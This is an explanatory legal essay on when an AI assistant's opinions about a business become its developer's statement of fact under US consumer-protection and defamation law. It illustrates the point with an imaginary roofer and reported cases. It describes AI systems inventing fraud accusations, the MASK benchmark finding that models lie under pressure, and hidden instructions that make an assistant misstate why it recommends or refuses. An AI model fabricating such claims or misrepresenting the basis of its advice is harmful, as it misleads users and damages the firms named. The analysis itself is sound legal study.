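# When an AI model's opinion counts as its developer's statement of fact

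## What does it mean for a model's judgment to be its developer's statement of fact?

American law holds businesses liable for false statements of fact but gives them much more freedom to voice opinions. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce both, often in the same sentence. People ask them for facts, such as filing deadlines and boiling points, and for opinions, such as which contractor to hire, whether a treatment is worth trying, or which president did worst on some issue. An *evaluative statement* is a judgment, ranking, recommendation or prediction given in an answer.

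Such a statement counts as a statement of fact by the company that built the model (the *developer*) only if a reasonable reader would find a factual claim in it, stated or implied. The law must also treat the company as the one making that claim, a step called *attribution*. The two bodies of law that then matter most are consumer-protection law, which protects the person who reads the answer, and defamation law, which protects the person or firm the answer is about.

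### A roofing firm and five answers

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether to hire Pellworth Roofing, an imaginary local firm that does decent work and has never faced a lawsuit. The assistant might give any of these answers:

- "Pellworth are the greatest roofers ever to climb a ladder."
- "I'd avoid them."
- "I'd avoid them, because they have been sued four times for fraud."
- "They are dishonest."
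- "I can't judge whether you should hire them."

The answer about the four lawsuits is the easiest to analyse, because anyone with access to court records can show it is false. The homeowner who believes it passes over a good roofer and perhaps pays more for a worse one. Pellworth loses the job and some of its reputation. The same sentence can deceive the homeowner and defame Pellworth, and each has a separate legal claim with its own requirements.

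The other answers are harder to classify. "I'd avoid them" contains nothing that could be checked in court records, though the homeowner may well assume it is based on some evidence. "They are dishonest" could be a loose insult or a claim that the firm cheats its customers. The extravagant praise might mislead a very trusting homeowner, but it cannot defame Pellworth. The refusal doesn't damage anyone's reputation unless its wording implies something bad.

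Something close to the lawsuit answer has already happened. Late in 2024, the sales staff of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no suit or settlement. The contractor sued Google in March 2025 and seeks more than $100 million, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts; in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. The customers who cancelled because of the false information also had a grievance, but they would have to bring it under different law.

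### How a model comes to give judgments

The sentence about Pellworth comes out of a process with several stages. People make choices at each stage, but nobody at the developer writes the sentence itself.

The developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, including many product reviews, complaints, legal news stories and forum arguments. A network that is good at predicting how a review of a roofer continues can also write one. Training rewards likely text, which is often true but need not be. When the training data contain little or nothing about a small firm, the network can produce what engineers call a hallucination, a plausible claim with no source, such as "sued four times for fraud".

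The developer next trains the assistant on preferences. Human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so raters prefer A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher and about 88% if it scores two points higher. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Models applying written guidelines now do much of the comparing. If raters or guidelines favour a frank "I'd avoid them" over a careful refusal, the assistant becomes franker about roofers in general, including those no rater considered.

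A rater with enough time could check the four lawsuits but has no comparable way to check whether the homeowner *should* avoid Pellworth, so the training signal for that part of the answer is little more than a preference. Developers revise these preferences. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* to the FTC notes that OpenAI reworked GPT-4o after finding it "overly flattering or agreeable", and calls the change a subjective editorial decision.

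Last, the company that offers the assistant to users, the *deployer*, adds instructions, usually in text that the user never sees. A home-repair marketplace could tell the model to recommend only contractors listed on its site, or never to comment on a named firm. It could also give the model search results or customer ratings. Sometimes the developer is also the deployer, as with Google's search summaries.

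### Claims about a model and claims by a model

When a company's website says "Our assistant is accurate", that is a claim *about* a model, whereas "They are dishonest", on the homeowner's screen, is a claim *by* a model. Most of the enforcement record so far concerns claims about models. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a filing published by the think tank TechFreedom, cites the Federal Trade Commission's actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all of which concerned what the companies said their products could do. DoNotPay, for example, had advertised a "robot lawyer". A person wrote those words, the company published them to win customers, and the Commission could test them against the product's performance. None of that is straightforwardly true of a sentence that a model generates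 for one homeowner.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal issued for public comment in July 2026, deals with companies that deliberately steer a model's answers towards undisclosed objectives. On the Commission's theory, AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim at accurate and useful answers, and hidden steering makes that claim false. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), from the law firm Covington, contrasts this focus on outputs with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. The change is smaller than that contrast suggests, because the misrepresentation is still a claim about the model, and the steered answers are evidence against it.

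Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a wrong answer caused by technical limits would not by itself violate the law, while overstating the system's accuracy could. If the assistant invented Pellworth's four lawsuits by accident, then, that sentence alone would not be a violation under the Commission's proposed theory. A marketing page promising that the assistant checks court records before it comments on a contractor might well be.

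Sayyed would apply deception law more narrowly, only to verifiable matters such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to consult. When someone asks for advice about a marriage or a view on a contested historical question, Sayyed argues, there is no single best output for the Commission to find, so it can't test whether an answer departs from one. This argument is persuasive when a model says only "I'd avoid them", but less so when the model goes on to cite four lawsuits, because the reason given for the advice is then an ordinary factual claim, even though the advice itself is a judgment.

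### The federal test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Congress did not define "deceptive". The working definition, which has three parts, comes from a letter in which the FTC (1983) summarised its past cases for a congressional committee. Lawyers call the letter the Deception Statement.

There must be a *representation, omission or practice* that is likely to mislead. A representation is anything a business says, implies or leaves out that conveys a factual message to a consumer. The FTC does not have to find that anyone was actually misled. An omission is deceptive only when the missing information was needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. The FTC says explicitly that an omission does not qualify just because the information would have helped consumers. On that reading, the refusal to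 judge Pellworth is hard to attack. It would be much easier to attack a warm recommendation of Pellworth that left out the referral fee Pellworth pays to the deployer.

The Commission then interprets the communication as *a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances* would. It considers the overall message, known as the net impression, rather than individual phrases. If reasonable people could take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller addresses a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. The agency developed these rules for advertisements that thousands of people see in the same form. An assistant's answer goes to one person, and that person's question and the earlier conversation would presumably count among the circumstances.

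Finally, the representation must be *material*, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, following the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business that pays to promote something presumably believes consumers care about it. This reasoning works for a slogan but fits a generated sentence poorly, because no one at the company chose to promote anything with that sentence. The difference would seldom matter in the Pellworth case, since almost anyone hiring a roofer would care about four fraud suits. A false answer about Pellworth plainly affects the choice of roofer. However, the developer sells the assistant, not the roof, and the answer may not affect anyone's decision to use the assistant, which is the kind of decision traditional advertising cases are about.

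The Deception Statement also makes conditional allowances for opinion and puffery, but none for good intentions. Puffery is praise too vague or exaggerated for ordinary people to take as fact. A company's motive is irrelevant to liability, and Sayyed, who otherwise criticizes the 2026 proposal, accepts this as settled.

Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, so neither the homeowner nor Pellworth can sue under it. The agency can bring its own administrative case, or ask a federal court to order the practice stopped under Section 13(b) of the Act, which Fair (2019) summarises. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not let the Commission recover consumers' losses. The Commission still has slower routes to refunds, and it can seek civil penalties mainly from companies that break an existing order or a specific trade rule.

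### State consumer-protection law

State laws fill much of that gap. Every state has a statute against deceptive practices, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)*, and many states also ban unfair or unconscionable ones. The treatise *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* sorts the statutes into two broad groups. "Little FTC Acts" copy the general language of Section 5, while others follow the Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a model law that lists specific forbidden practices. The list includes disparaging another's business by a false or misleading representation of fact, so in a state that has adopted the model law, Pellworth might seek an injunction without suing for defamation.

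The great difference from federal law is that consumers can sue for themselves, alongside the state attorney general. How much that is worth depends heavily on the state. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, compared all fifty statutes, and although legislatures have amended some of them since, several of the obstacles in that survey would matter a good deal to a homeowner with a grievance against an AI company:

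- Seven states made consumers prove that the practice affects the public at large or happens regularly. A homeowner who received a one-off invention about one roofer could struggle to show that.
- Twenty-one states barred suits over intangible injury. The homeowner who paid a dearer roofer has a loss to point to, while one who merely received a false answer may have none.
- Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required even the attorney general to prove that the business acted knowingly or intentionally, which Section 5 does not.
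- Alaska and Florida could make a consumer who sued in good faith and lost pay the company's legal fees.

The remedies vary as much. Civil penalties in the survey ran from $1,000 to $50,000 in most states, and a penalty that applies to each violation adds up quickly when a product answers millions of questions. Private plaintiffs can usually recover their losses and often their attorney's fees. Some states multiply the award. In Alaska, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a consumer who loses money can recover three times the actual damages. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025) urged states to make private suits easier, in particular by removing the requirement to prove individual monetary harm.

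### Defamation

Pellworth's own claim would normally be defamation, which is also state law, within limits that the First Amendment sets. EFF's *Defamation*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the standard elements from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law:

1. a false and defamatory statement about someone else;
2. publication to a third party, without a legal privilege to make it;
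3. fault, amounting at least to negligence;
4. either provable financial harm or a kind of statement for which the law does not demand such proof.

The lawsuit answer fits the elements of defamation well because it is false, names Pellworth, and would lower the firm in a customer's eyes. One homeowner is enough of an audience. Many states don't require a plaintiff to prove specific losses when a statement accuses a business of dishonesty in its trade. "They are dishonest" meets most of the same elements, provided that a court reads it as an assertion of fact. Pellworth may also have to prove that the statement is false. According to the Digital Media Law Project, plaintiffs carry that burden in matters of public concern, but many states require the defendant to prove truth in purely private matters.

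Defamation law differs from consumer-protection law on fault. A private plaintiff must generally show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called actual malice, although it doesn't require spite. Adams (2026) restated it from Supreme Court precedent in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling on AI-generated accusations against the activist Robby Starbuck. A small roofer would probably count as a private plaintiff. But no employee of the developer saw the sentence before the homeowner did, so a negligence inquiry has to look at how the company built, tested and corrected the system.

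A defamation claim can fail for lack of fault even when the statement is plainly false. In 2023, a journalist received a ChatGPT response stating that the radio host Mark Walters had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights group. Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after finding neither negligence nor actual malice, the ABA Journal reported. Lack of fault would not have been a defence under Section 5 of the FTC Act, though the Federal Trade Commission would have had to show that the company made a misleading and material representation.

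The person or firm harmed by the statement sues, and the usual remedy is money. Damages can cover lost business and, for individuals, humiliation and distress, with punitive damages in limited circumstances. According to the Digital Media Law Project, some states allow certain kinds of damages only if the plaintiff first asked the defendant to correct or remove the statement. To comply, a developer has to change what its model is likely to generate, in new wording, for the next person who asks, whereas a newspaper can edit a page. Starbuck alleges that complaints to Google began in December 2023 and that Google's models were still producing new false accusations in October 2025.

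## When does consumer-protection law treat an opinion as a statement of fact?

Adding "I think" to a statement makes it less certain but does not exempt it from consumer-protection law. A listener may still reasonably take the opinion to imply a fact, usually that the speaker knows something that supports it. If an assistant tells a homeowner "I'd avoid them", much depends on what evidence the homeowner may fairly assume it has. The FTC's 1983 letter on deception, the common law of misrepresentation and a 2015 Supreme Court decision about securities are broadly similar on this point because all three draw on one rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*.

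### The FTC's position on opinions

In the Deception Statement, the FTC described some claims as unlikely to deceive reasonable consumers and wrote that it "generally will not" bring advertising cases over them. These claims include puffery and subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. They also include correctly stated opinions, but only "if consumers understand the source and limitations of the opinion".

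The agency took its definition of an opinion from the Restatement. An opinion expresses either an uncertain belief that some fact exists or a judgment about quality, value, authenticity and the like. "I think Pellworth has been sued" is an opinion of the first kind, and "Pellworth does shoddy work" is one of the second.

An opinion can still be deceptive when the speaker does not honestly hold it, when it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or when the listener reasonably takes it as an implied statement of fact. An assistant that answered "In my twenty years of inspecting roofs, I've learned to avoid firms like this" would misrepresent its qualifications, regardless of how good Pellworth's work is.

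In an endnote, the agency went further and said it generally treats representations of expert opinion as representations of fact, because consumers can generally rely on an expert's opinion at common law. That is awkward for companies that market an assistant as an expert. Sayyed classes slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, which may well be right if the slogan is the only thing at issue. But a slogan can also affect how customers interpret the assistant's later judgments, and someone who was promised an expert has some reason to take "I'd avoid them" as expert advice.

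Sayyed also argues that the FTC leaves opinions alone "precisely because they are not susceptible of truth or falsity". The agency gave a different reason in 1983, which was that such claims are unlikely to deceive people who understand where an opinion comes from and how far to trust it. If the test were whether anyone could prove the sentence false, a bare "I'd avoid them" could never be deceptive. Under the agency's reasoning, it could deceive homeowners who do not realise how little it may be based on, since the same confident sentence might rest on a dozen customer reviews or on no information about Pellworth at all.

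### Puffery

In the best-known modern puffery case, Pizza Hut sued Papa John's in 1998 over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", which Papa John's had adopted in 1995. It sued under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that competitors, rather than consumers, use against false advertising. In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), Judge Jolly wrote for the Fifth Circuit that puffery takes at least two forms: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, or a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to mere opinion. A statement of fact, by contrast, is a claim that people can test against evidence and find true or false. "Better" has no measurable meaning when applied to pizza, and the court did not see how joining two unmeasurable phrases could produce a measurable one.

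The slogan took on a more definite meaning when Papa John's put it at the end of ads comparing its fresh-packed tomatoes, filtered water and fresh dough with its rivals' tomato paste, tap water and frozen dough. Pizza Hut conceded that the descriptions were true but presented evidence that these differences didn't make the pizza any better, and the jury found the ads misleading. The appeals court accepted that finding. It reasoned that Papa John's had defined "better" in these ads, so the slogan was no longer mere opinion there.

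Pizza Hut still lost. Because the individual statements were literally true, it had to prove that their misleading message was likely to influence buyers, and it had little evidence of this. One study found that 48% of respondents thought Papa John's had better ingredients than other national chains, but nobody could tell whether that belief came from the ads or from eating the pizza. The court also rejected a permanent ban on the slogan, since only 31 of the 278 ads in evidence even arguably made the misleading comparisons. The FTC would have found influence easier to prove, because it can presume that claims about a product's central characteristics matter to buyers.

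In an earlier case, the FTC also considered context when it rejected the puffery defence of a seller that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable, even though nobody would expect an actual miracle.

Both cases involved companies praising their own goods, and buyers know to discount that kind of praise. An assistant that praises Pellworth appears to have no stake, so a homeowner has less reason to discount what it says. "The greatest roofers ever to climb a ladder" is still puffery, because nobody would take it literally, whoever said it. "One of the best roofers in the area" is harder to classify. It is an ordinary boast on the side of Pellworth's van, but in an assistant's answer it sounds like the result of a comparison.

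### What an opinion implies about its basis

In the Illinois case *Oltmer v. Zamora*, house buyers said that Juanita Jones, who was showing them properties, had described the builder of one house as "very reputable" and "one of the best in the area". They said Jones knew that the builder had never built anything before and did not disclose a family tie to the Zamoras. The defendants sharply disputed this account. The house turned out to be more than a foot higher on one side than on the other. The court considered that such praise, from someone who knew of the builder's inexperience, could support a misrepresentation claim.

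The underlying rule is section 539 of the Restatement, which applies when someone gives an opinion about facts that the speaker has not disclosed and the listener does not know. The listener may sometimes reasonably infer that the speaker knows of nothing incompatible with the opinion, and sometimes also that the speaker knows enough to justify it. Jones's praise would fail even on the weaker inference, because a complete lack of experience is hard to reconcile with being one of the best builders in the area.

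It is most natural to infer that a speaker knows facts supporting an opinion when the speaker is in a much better position to know than the listener. An English court applied this reasoning in 1884 to a seller who had described a tenant as "most desirable" although the tenant was behind with the rent. The inference weakens if the speaker sets out the relevant facts, because the listener can weigh them and has less reason to assume there are others.

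A prediction can also imply that the speaker has a basis for it. O'Flaherty's *Opinions of an Industry Experienced May Constitute Statements of Fact* describes *Duhl v. Nash Realty*, a 1981 Illinois decision about a realtor who told a client that a house would sell "very quickly" for between $162,000 and $163,000. The house did not sell quickly, and the realtor had overvalued it by $20,000. The appellate court allowed the consumer-fraud claim to go ahead.

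Section 539 is part of fraud law, which normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Consumer statutes often require less. In California, according to the legal-research service Trellis, someone seeking an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. When it is unclear whether a statement is fact or opinion, California courts leave the question to the jury, or to the judge if there is no jury, so a company cannot count on getting such a case dismissed early.

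### Omnicare and the three ways an opinion can mislead

The most detailed modern analysis is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. Buyers suing under section 11 don't have to prove intent to deceive.

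Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the funds' argument that Omnicare's opinion was a false statement of fact simply because it had turned out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits they might be wrong, and finding that the coffee is cold does not make the sentence untrue. But Kagan described three ways an opinion can still create liability.

An *insincere* opinion can contain a false statement of fact, because anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it. A chief executive who says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available", knowing that they rank second, has made a false statement about her own beliefs. The Court excused an executive who disbelieves her stated opinion if it turns out to be correct, because this is unlikely to harm anyone.

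An opinion may contain an *embedded fact*. If an executive says, "I believe our TVs are the best because we use a patented technology that our competitors lack," the claim about the technology is a statement of fact, and the words "I believe" do not protect it.

The speaker may also *omit facts about the basis* for the opinion. A company may sincerely say "We believe our conduct is lawful," but investors would expect it to have made some serious legal inquiry first. The statement could mislead them if the company had consulted no lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. A company need not disclose every contrary view, however. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer proves to be right. An investor who sues must identify a particular missing fact about what the company knew or what inquiry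 it made. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test and did not decide whether Omnicare's own statement was misleading.

Context affects how much inquiry an opinion implies. Investors expect more care in a formal filing than in casual conversation. A specific opinion also suggests more investigation than a vague one. The Court contrasted a company's stated belief that it has 1.3 million TVs in its warehouse with a stated belief that it has enough to meet demand.

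Justice Antonin Scalia agreed about insincerity and embedded facts but thought the majority had nearly reversed the common-law rule on when an opinion implies a reasonable basis. Scalia argued that most listeners take "I believe" to mean that the speaker is *not* asserting a fact. The common law let them assume a reasonable basis only in special cases, such as a doctor advising a patient or an expert speaking as an expert. People may rely on a jeweller's opinion of a diamond, but they don't assume that a jeweller's opinion on a point of law rests on an educated investigation. In Scalia's view, even an expert implies only that they have made an investigation they consider adequate. The majority answered that a company has special knowledge of its own business, and that section 11 imposes liability regardless of intent.

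Both approaches are hard to apply to an AI assistant. It will discuss diamonds and law with equal confidence, so Scalia's distinction gives little guidance about when its opinions count as expert. The majority's point about special knowledge is easier to apply. The developer may know no more about Pellworth than the homeowner does, but it is far better placed to know whether its system looked anything up before answering. But a chat is much less formal than a registration statement, so a reasonable homeowner should probably expect less inquiry behind it.

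*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it does not bind courts applying consumer law. Lower courts have extended its reasoning to other securities claims, including fraud, but there is no comparable body of consumer cases. Still, there is a good argument for applying that reasoning to consumer law. The Court said its principles are also found in the common law of misrepresentation, and quoted section 539 as support. The FTC had cited the same section in 1983 for its own exceptions. Section 5 of the FTC Act, like section 11, does not require intent, which removes one of Scalia's objections.

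### What would count as a reasonable basis?

Under advertising law's own rule about implied evidence, called *substantiation*, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC's Deception Statement explains that most ads making objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them. If the advertiser has none, the ad gives consumers a false impression.

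The requirement that advertisers have evidence for their claims goes back to *Pfizer* (1972), an FTC case about a sunburn treatment. The agency exempted puffery, reasoning that nobody would expect documentation for it. It later issued a separate Statement on Advertising Substantiation, which it pairs with the Deception Statement in its policy on food advertising. The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. An advertiser that claims a particular level of proof must have it.

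In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the company had deceptively advertised pomegranate juice as a way to treat or prevent disease. The court let the agency require at least one randomised controlled trial before the company made such claims again, but rejected a general requirement of two. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a small-business guide, the agency pays closest attention to health and safety claims and to claims that consumers would have trouble evaluating for themselves. For example, a homeowner may not discover a roofer's bad work until it rains. The agency is less interested in matters of taste, such as the flavour of a cola, which consumers can judge by drinking it.

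This is hard to apply to a generated judgment, even if a court treated the answer like an advertisement. An advertiser can collect evidence before it publishes a slogan, but nobody at the developer collects evidence about Pellworth before the model produces a sentence about the firm. Any reasonable basis would have to come from the sources the system used for that answer, or from earlier tests of its reliability on similar questions.

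Before saying that a contractor was "sued four times for fraud", the assistant would probably need to have checked court records. Searching them is fairly cheap, and a false accusation can do serious harm. Good overall test results would be a poor substitute for that search. Suppose a developer tests its assistant on 1,000 contractors, 10 of whom have faced fraud suits. The assistant reports all 10 but also invents suits against 30 of the other 990. It is right about 970 contractors, an accuracy of 97%, but 30 of its 40 fraud accusations are false.

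"I'd avoid them" needs less support, because at most it implies that something known about Pellworth counts against the firm. Several relevant complaints about the firm might be enough. General patterns learned from complaints about other roofers would not be enough, unless the answer made clear that it was based only on those patterns.

Private plaintiffs may be unable to use the substantiation rule. In a federal appeal over advertising for a dietary supplement, Judge Erickson wrote that California's main consumer statutes do not let private plaintiffs enforce the state's substantiation provisions. The plaintiff had to allege facts showing that the advertising claims were false. A Californian homeowner who could prove only that the developer had no evidence against Pellworth might therefore lose a case that a public enforcer could win. The homeowner could reply that the implied claim, "something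 is known against this firm", was false. A court would then have to decide whether the homeowner was really alleging that the claim was false, or only that the developer lacked evidence for it.

### Whose sincerity counts?

The FTC and the Supreme Court treat an opinion as misleading if the speaker does not honestly hold it. When an AI model generates the opinion, it is unclear who would have to hold it.

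No one at the developer has an opinion about Pellworth. If the law required the company to believe each of the model's judgments, all of them would be insincere, including the good advice. A plaintiff could almost never prove insincerity if the law instead required showing that someone at the company thought the judgment was wrong, because no employee had considered the question.

The alternative is to look for sincerity in the model. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but researchers can test the narrower question of whether a model's statements under pressure match the answers it gives without pressure. Richard Ren and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the MASK benchmark. They first asked a model neutrally about a proposition and treated its consistent answer as its belief. They then gave it a reason to say something else, for example by making it a public-relations assistant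 for a company with something to hide. They counted a statement as dishonest if it contradicted the model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

Tests of this kind could help in a case about Pellworth. If the model consistently rates the firm as sound when asked neutrally, but advises against it whenever a marketplace's hidden instructions favour a rival, its advice is fairly close to an opinion not honestly held. One can say so without deciding whether the model has a mind. If the model instead reports the four imaginary lawsuits however anyone asks, it is honest in the researchers' sense but wrong.

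The method is less useful when the model knows almost nothing about a firm, because the model's neutral answers may vary between attempts, leaving no stable belief to contradict. It also works best for propositions with a checkable answer, which "you should avoid them" doesn't have. A contradiction in the model's answers is not evidence of what anyone at the company knew.

For these reasons, it seems better for a court to ask what the opinion was based on than whether it was sincere. The marketplace knows what instructions it wrote. If its assistant presents a recommendation as an independent judgment when a hidden instruction dictated it, the answer misrepresents the basis of the opinion. Such misrepresentation is a separate exception in the FTC's letter. The agency's 2026 proposal would base a broader theory of deception on this kind of hidden steering.

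### The five answers

The table shows how each test applies to the answers about Pellworth, assuming that the law treats each answer as the company's own statement and that the answer matters to the homeowner's decision.

| Answer | Puffery? | Embedded fact | Implied basis | Substantiation | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The greatest roofers ever to climb a ladder" | Yes, unless specific claims around it give it meaning | None | Very little | Not needed | Unlikely to matter |
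| "I'd avoid them" | No | None | Something known counts against the firm | Needed only for that implied claim | Doubtful if hidden instructions produced it |
| "I'd avoid them, because they have been sued four times for fraud" | No | The lawsuits, which are false | Stated openly, and false | Needed, probably from court records | No defence |
| "They are dishonest" | Only if it reads as a loose insult | Possibly that the firm cheats customers | Knowledge of dishonest conduct | Needed if it reads as a factual charge | Doubtful if hidden instructions produced it |
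| "I can't judge whether you should hire them" | No | That the assistant is unable to judge | It lacks the information or ability | Little needed | Doubtful if the system could judge but had orders not to |

The refusal can also mislead, because "I can't" is a factual statement about the assistant. If the system had found several serious complaints but the deployer had told it never to comment on named firms, "I can't judge" would be untrue. The assistant could accurately have said, "I don't comment on individual firms." Whether the untrue statement deceived the homeowner would depend on what they did next. If they took the refusal to mean that there was nothing to find, they might hire a firm they would have rejected had they known about the complaints.

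Whether "They are dishonest" sounds like a factual claim depends heavily on the conversation around it. It sounds like an answer when it follows a question about whether Pellworth pads its invoices, but it may not sound like a factual claim at the end of a joking exchange about roofers in general.

The legal disagreement matters most for the bare "I'd avoid them." If the system had no information about Pellworth, the homeowner could plausibly argue under the *Omnicare* majority's approach that the answer was misleading because it left this out. Under Scalia's approach, the homeowner would first have to show that people reasonably treat the assistant as an expert on local roofers, and the company would reply that people know it isn't one. Both sides would naturally turn to surveys of what users assume about such answers.

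## How have courts treated ratings, rankings and estimates made by formula?

Long before ChatGPT, companies published judgments that no employee had written. Search engines ranked websites, property sites estimated house prices, and rating firms scored lawyers, charter airlines and bonds. When people sued over the results, courts usually treated a number or label produced by a formula as an opinion rather than a statement of fact. Most of the exceptions involve outputs that someone could check, raters who knew things their readers could not find out, or payments that readers didn't know about.

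### A formula can produce an opinion

Search King brokered advertising on websites that ranked highly on Google. Google decided that this trade undermined its rankings and lowered Search King's own PageRank, its score for a web page's importance. Search King sued in 2002 for interference with its contracts. A federal court in Oklahoma refused in January 2003 to make Google restore the score, according to Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc.* The court called PageRank an opinion about a site's significance and said that other search engines, using other methods, would reach different opinions. Google had already restored the score, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*, but Search King continued the suit "as a matter of principle" until the court dismissed it that May.

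Google admitted that it had deliberately lowered the score below what its normal algorithm would have given. The court still found nothing provably false in it. This makes *Search King* a very favourable precedent for developers, and *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* cites it for the view that the Constitution fully protects search results. But the plaintiff was the company Google had ranked, and it sued over lost business, so the court did not have to consider whether Google had misled its users.

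Search King's lawyer also pointed out that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective. "How does one 'invent' an opinion?" the lawyer asked, in a comment reproduced in CITP Blog's *No Injunction for SearchKing*. The post sees no contradiction in calling a computed result an opinion, but concedes that a page's rank need not reflect any particular person's judgment. KinderStart, another website unhappy with its ranking, also argued that a mathematically generated score was more than an opinion. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (2007) ended that case in Google's favour.

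A calculation can be an opinion because somebody chose what to calculate. Avvo, a lawyer directory, scored lawyers from one to ten and gave the Seattle lawyer John Henry Browne a 5.5 despite his 35 years of experience. Browne sued under Washington's consumer-protection law. In *Browne v. Avvo, Inc.* (W.D. Wash. 2007), Judge Robert Lasnik reasoned that Avvo had decided how much weight to give experience, discipline and client reviews, and that two people with the same data could arrive at very different scores. He concluded that no reasonable consumer would think Avvo was stating as fact that Browne is a 5.5. The plaintiffs noted that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg scored lower than Avvo's chief executive. Lasnik accepted that this was surprising but didn't think it proved either score false.

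This reasoning applies less well to a language model. Nobody at the developer decided how much a roofer's punctuality should count against price. Training guidelines and preference ratings reflect human choices, but only general ones. Neither the developer nor the homeowner can list the factors behind the model's "I'd avoid them," whereas Avvo could list the factors behind a rating of 5.5.

House-price estimates are harder to defend as opinions than lawyer scores, because a later sale gives a figure to compare them with. Zillow's "Zestimates" cover about 100 million properties. The formula uses public data such as tax assessments and nearby sales, and nobody from Zillow inspects the building. Vipul Patel wanted $1.495 million for a house that Zillow valued at $1,333,350, about 11% lower, and said that the estimate had scared buyers away. In *Patel v. Zillow* (2019), the Seventh Circuit held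 that the estimates were opinions and so fell outside Illinois's deceptive-practices statute. The court relied on Zillow's labelling of them as estimates. Zillow had also published its error rates, which showed that the median error was below 6% but that about 15% of estimates missed the sale price by more than 20%.

The court also explained why Zillow could refuse to change or remove individual estimates. Suppose two houses are each worth $500,000, and the formula puts one at $470,000 and the other at $530,000, so the errors cancel out. If the first owner persuades Zillow to delete the low estimate, the remaining one is $30,000 too high, and buyers are worse off. This is a good argument for errors scattered around a true value, but it would not help a developer whose model invents four lawsuits against Pellworth, because removing that error makes the system more accurate for everyone.

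### Outputs that someone can check

A rating company can get its underlying facts wrong even if the rating itself is an opinion. ARG/US, or ARGUS, sold safety ratings of charter airlines. In 2001 it gave Aviation Charter, a Minnesota operator, its lowest rating, "Does Not Qualify". The following year one of the operator's planes crashed, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven other people, and a newspaper reported the rating. Aviation Charter sued for defamation and under Minnesota's deceptive-practices statute.

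In *Aviation Charter, Inc. v. Aviation Research Group/US* (2005), the Eighth Circuit treated the rating separately from the data behind it. Analysts at Aviation Research Group/US (ARGUS) took incidents from government databases, scored each from one to ten, gave recent ones more weight and compared the total with those of similar-sized carriers. The court considered the rating a subjective reading of objective data, so nobody could prove the rating false. But ARGUS had also apparently told a newspaper that Aviation Charter and its affiliates had drawn 15 "enforcement actions", when most of these were milder administrative actions. The court called that statement false. Aviation Charter still lost on this point, but only because the newspaper article immediately added that most of the violations were minor and also reported much worse things about a crash.

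The Eighth Circuit remarked that ARGUS's comparison would probably have been harder to verify if ARGUS had given no basis for it. The court was asking whether anyone could prove the statement about the airline false, and that test gives a rater a reason to say nothing about its evidence. *Omnicare* encourages disclosure, because courts applying it consider what the reader would assume about the speaker's evidence. An unexplained "I'd avoid them" is hard to prove false, but it may mislead readers about the evidence behind it.

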